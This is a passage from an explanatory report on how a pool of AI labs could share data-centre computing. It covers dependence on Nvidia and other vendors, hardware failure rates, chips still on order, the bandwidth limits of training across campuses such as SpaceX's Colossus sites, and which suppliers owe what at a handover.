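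Nvidia makes much of the networking equipment too, including Ethernet switches and network cards at Colossus 1. Its servers connect GPUs with its own high-speed links. Many of these parts can't be replaced with another company's, so an operator depends on Nvidia for spares long after buying the chips.

Large clusters need constant repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or almost eight a day. More than half came from problems with the GPUs or their memory. At the same rate per chip, a site with 220,000 GPUs would have about 100 a day. Many of these faults need only a restart, but some need a new part.

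### What could a vendor withhold?

A vendor that objected to a pool could do little to stop an installed Nvidia chip from working. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches and shouldn't have any. The vendor could still refuse to provide engineers, software updates or spare parts, as far as its contracts with the owner allowed.

The damage would build up slowly. If 5% of the chips on the 100,000-chip campus failed permanently each year and the owner had no spares, 95,000 working chips would remain after one year and about 90,000 after two. The real loss might be larger, because a broken GPU can make the other GPUs in its server unusable until someone replaces the broken one. Missing security updates could become a problem sooner, especially on a campus that rival labs share.

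The chip vendor usually has no reason to do anything when the tenant changes. A cloud provider such as Oracle or CoreWeave bought the Nvidia chips and holds the warranty, so it remains the customer for repairs whichever lab is using them. This is one practical advantage of leaving the hardware with its owner, because a pool that bought the chips would have to get Nvidia to honour the old warranty or negotiate a new one.

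Google and Amazon could do more harm, because they supply the cloud service as well as the chips. Either could stop a tenant from logging in. They could also cooperate nominally while sending inexperienced engineers or fixing the pool's compiler faults after their own. A pool's contract with each company would need to specify response times and access to the same software versions the company's own teams use.

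### Chips on order but not delivered

If one of Oracle's tenants leaves, the GPUs Oracle has ordered from Nvidia still go to Oracle, which decides who uses them. A pool that wants those chips would need Oracle to promise it access. When a vendor leases directly to a lab, as Broadcom does to Anthropic, the pool would need the vendor to accept it as the new customer for the remaining deliveries. Lenders who pay for racks as they arrive might also stop paying until they had approved the change.

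A pool can't always send chips to a more convenient site. A rack of 72 GB200 GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so a hall built for air-cooled servers can't use it without major work. Redirecting a delivery to another campus could leave the chips uninstalled there while the expensive hall meant for them sits empty.

In a shortage, vendors also choose which buyers to serve first. If a contract's delivery dates are loose, Nvidia could move a pool's supplier down the queue without breaching the contract. According to capefearadvisors, Google could leave its contract with SpaceX, or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee, if SpaceX missed the 30 September deadline and a further month of grace. Such a clause protects the customer's money, but a pool with a training run planned for October would still be short of chips.

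### Why several campuses aren't one machine

SpaceX had more control over its Memphis sites than any pool is likely to have over its members' data centres, and it still couldn't make them work as one. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) reports that the company planned to train its largest models across three campuses. People familiar with the matter told Ludlow that delays arose when SpaceX connected Colossus 1 to two sites more than 10 miles away, and that the network equipment was ageing. Faster chips at the other sites also had to wait for the older ones at Colossus 1.

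SpaceX didn't comment on that account, which relies on unnamed sources but is consistent with Musk's statement that training had already moved to Colossus 2. The trouble came from joining Colossus 1 to other clusters, and reports that it couldn't train Grok at all are overstated. Epoch AI notes that in February 2025 the lab reported running jobs there on more than 150,000 GPUs, and Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) described it that September as the largest fully operational cluster working as a single system.

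In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different examples, then combine their corrections to the model before any of them starts the next step. A trillion-parameter model needs one correction per parameter, so at 2 bytes each, the groups exchange about 2 terabytes per step. A link between two campuses running at one terabit per second would take 16 seconds to carry that much data. If the calculations for each step took 10 seconds, the chips could spend more time waiting for data than computing.

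Connections inside a campus are far faster. If each of 100,000 GPUs has a 400-gigabit connection, their combined capacity is 40,000 terabits a second. A company can lay more fibre between sites, and at 100 terabits a second the same exchange would take 0.16 seconds. A distance of 10 miles adds little delay, since light travels that far through fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond. SpaceX's difficulty therefore probably had more to do with its equipment than with the distance.

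Other companies have trained models across sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call Google the master of the technique. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres. Later that year, Microsoft connected its new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network. Google and Microsoft each controlled the network equipment at both ends. To pool an Amazon campus with a Google one, both companies would have to install compatible equipment, agree on who pays for the fibre, and let a competitor's traffic into their buildings.

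The sites can also communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites merge their copies. With 500 steps of 10 seconds each, a 16-second transfer would happen about every 83 minutes and take 0.3% of the time. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents. That model is about a hundredth the size of the trillion-parameter example. Merging less often can also make a model learn less from the same amount of computing.

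A pool could avoid most of the problem by giving each campus a separate job. One could train the main model while others ran experiments, served customers or produced answers for reinforcement learning. The answers are mostly text and take up little space, and a site that produces them needs only an occasional updated copy of the weights. The pool's largest single run would still have to fit on one campus, or on a few with very good links, so it couldn't use all of the pool's computing power.

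### Who supplies what

Electricity can hold up a handover even when the building and chips are ready. SpaceXAI is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring all its systems fully online, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). Many developers have similar plans, and *How AI is powered* (Better Data Center Project, 2026) counts 177 gigawatts of proposed gas generation dedicated to data centres. At those sites, a pool may depend on the generators' owner, its fuel contracts and its pollution permits, as well as on the local utility.

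A large training run makes a site's power use swing, so the operator may also have to warn the utility before the pool switches the site from inference to training.

| Company | At the handover | While the pool uses the site |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider or other operator | New accounts, erased drives, separate networks, test results | Technicians, security, repairs and a record of each member's use |
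| Chip vendor | Compilers, clean firmware and engineers to help with set-up | Spare parts, security updates and the chips still on order |
| Landlord | Access for the new tenant's security inspectors, and proof that the cooling works | The building, cooling, guards and routes for fibre |
| Power company or generator owner | Confirmation that the supply continues and can handle the planned work | Electricity, notice of outages, and fuel and permits for on-site generators |
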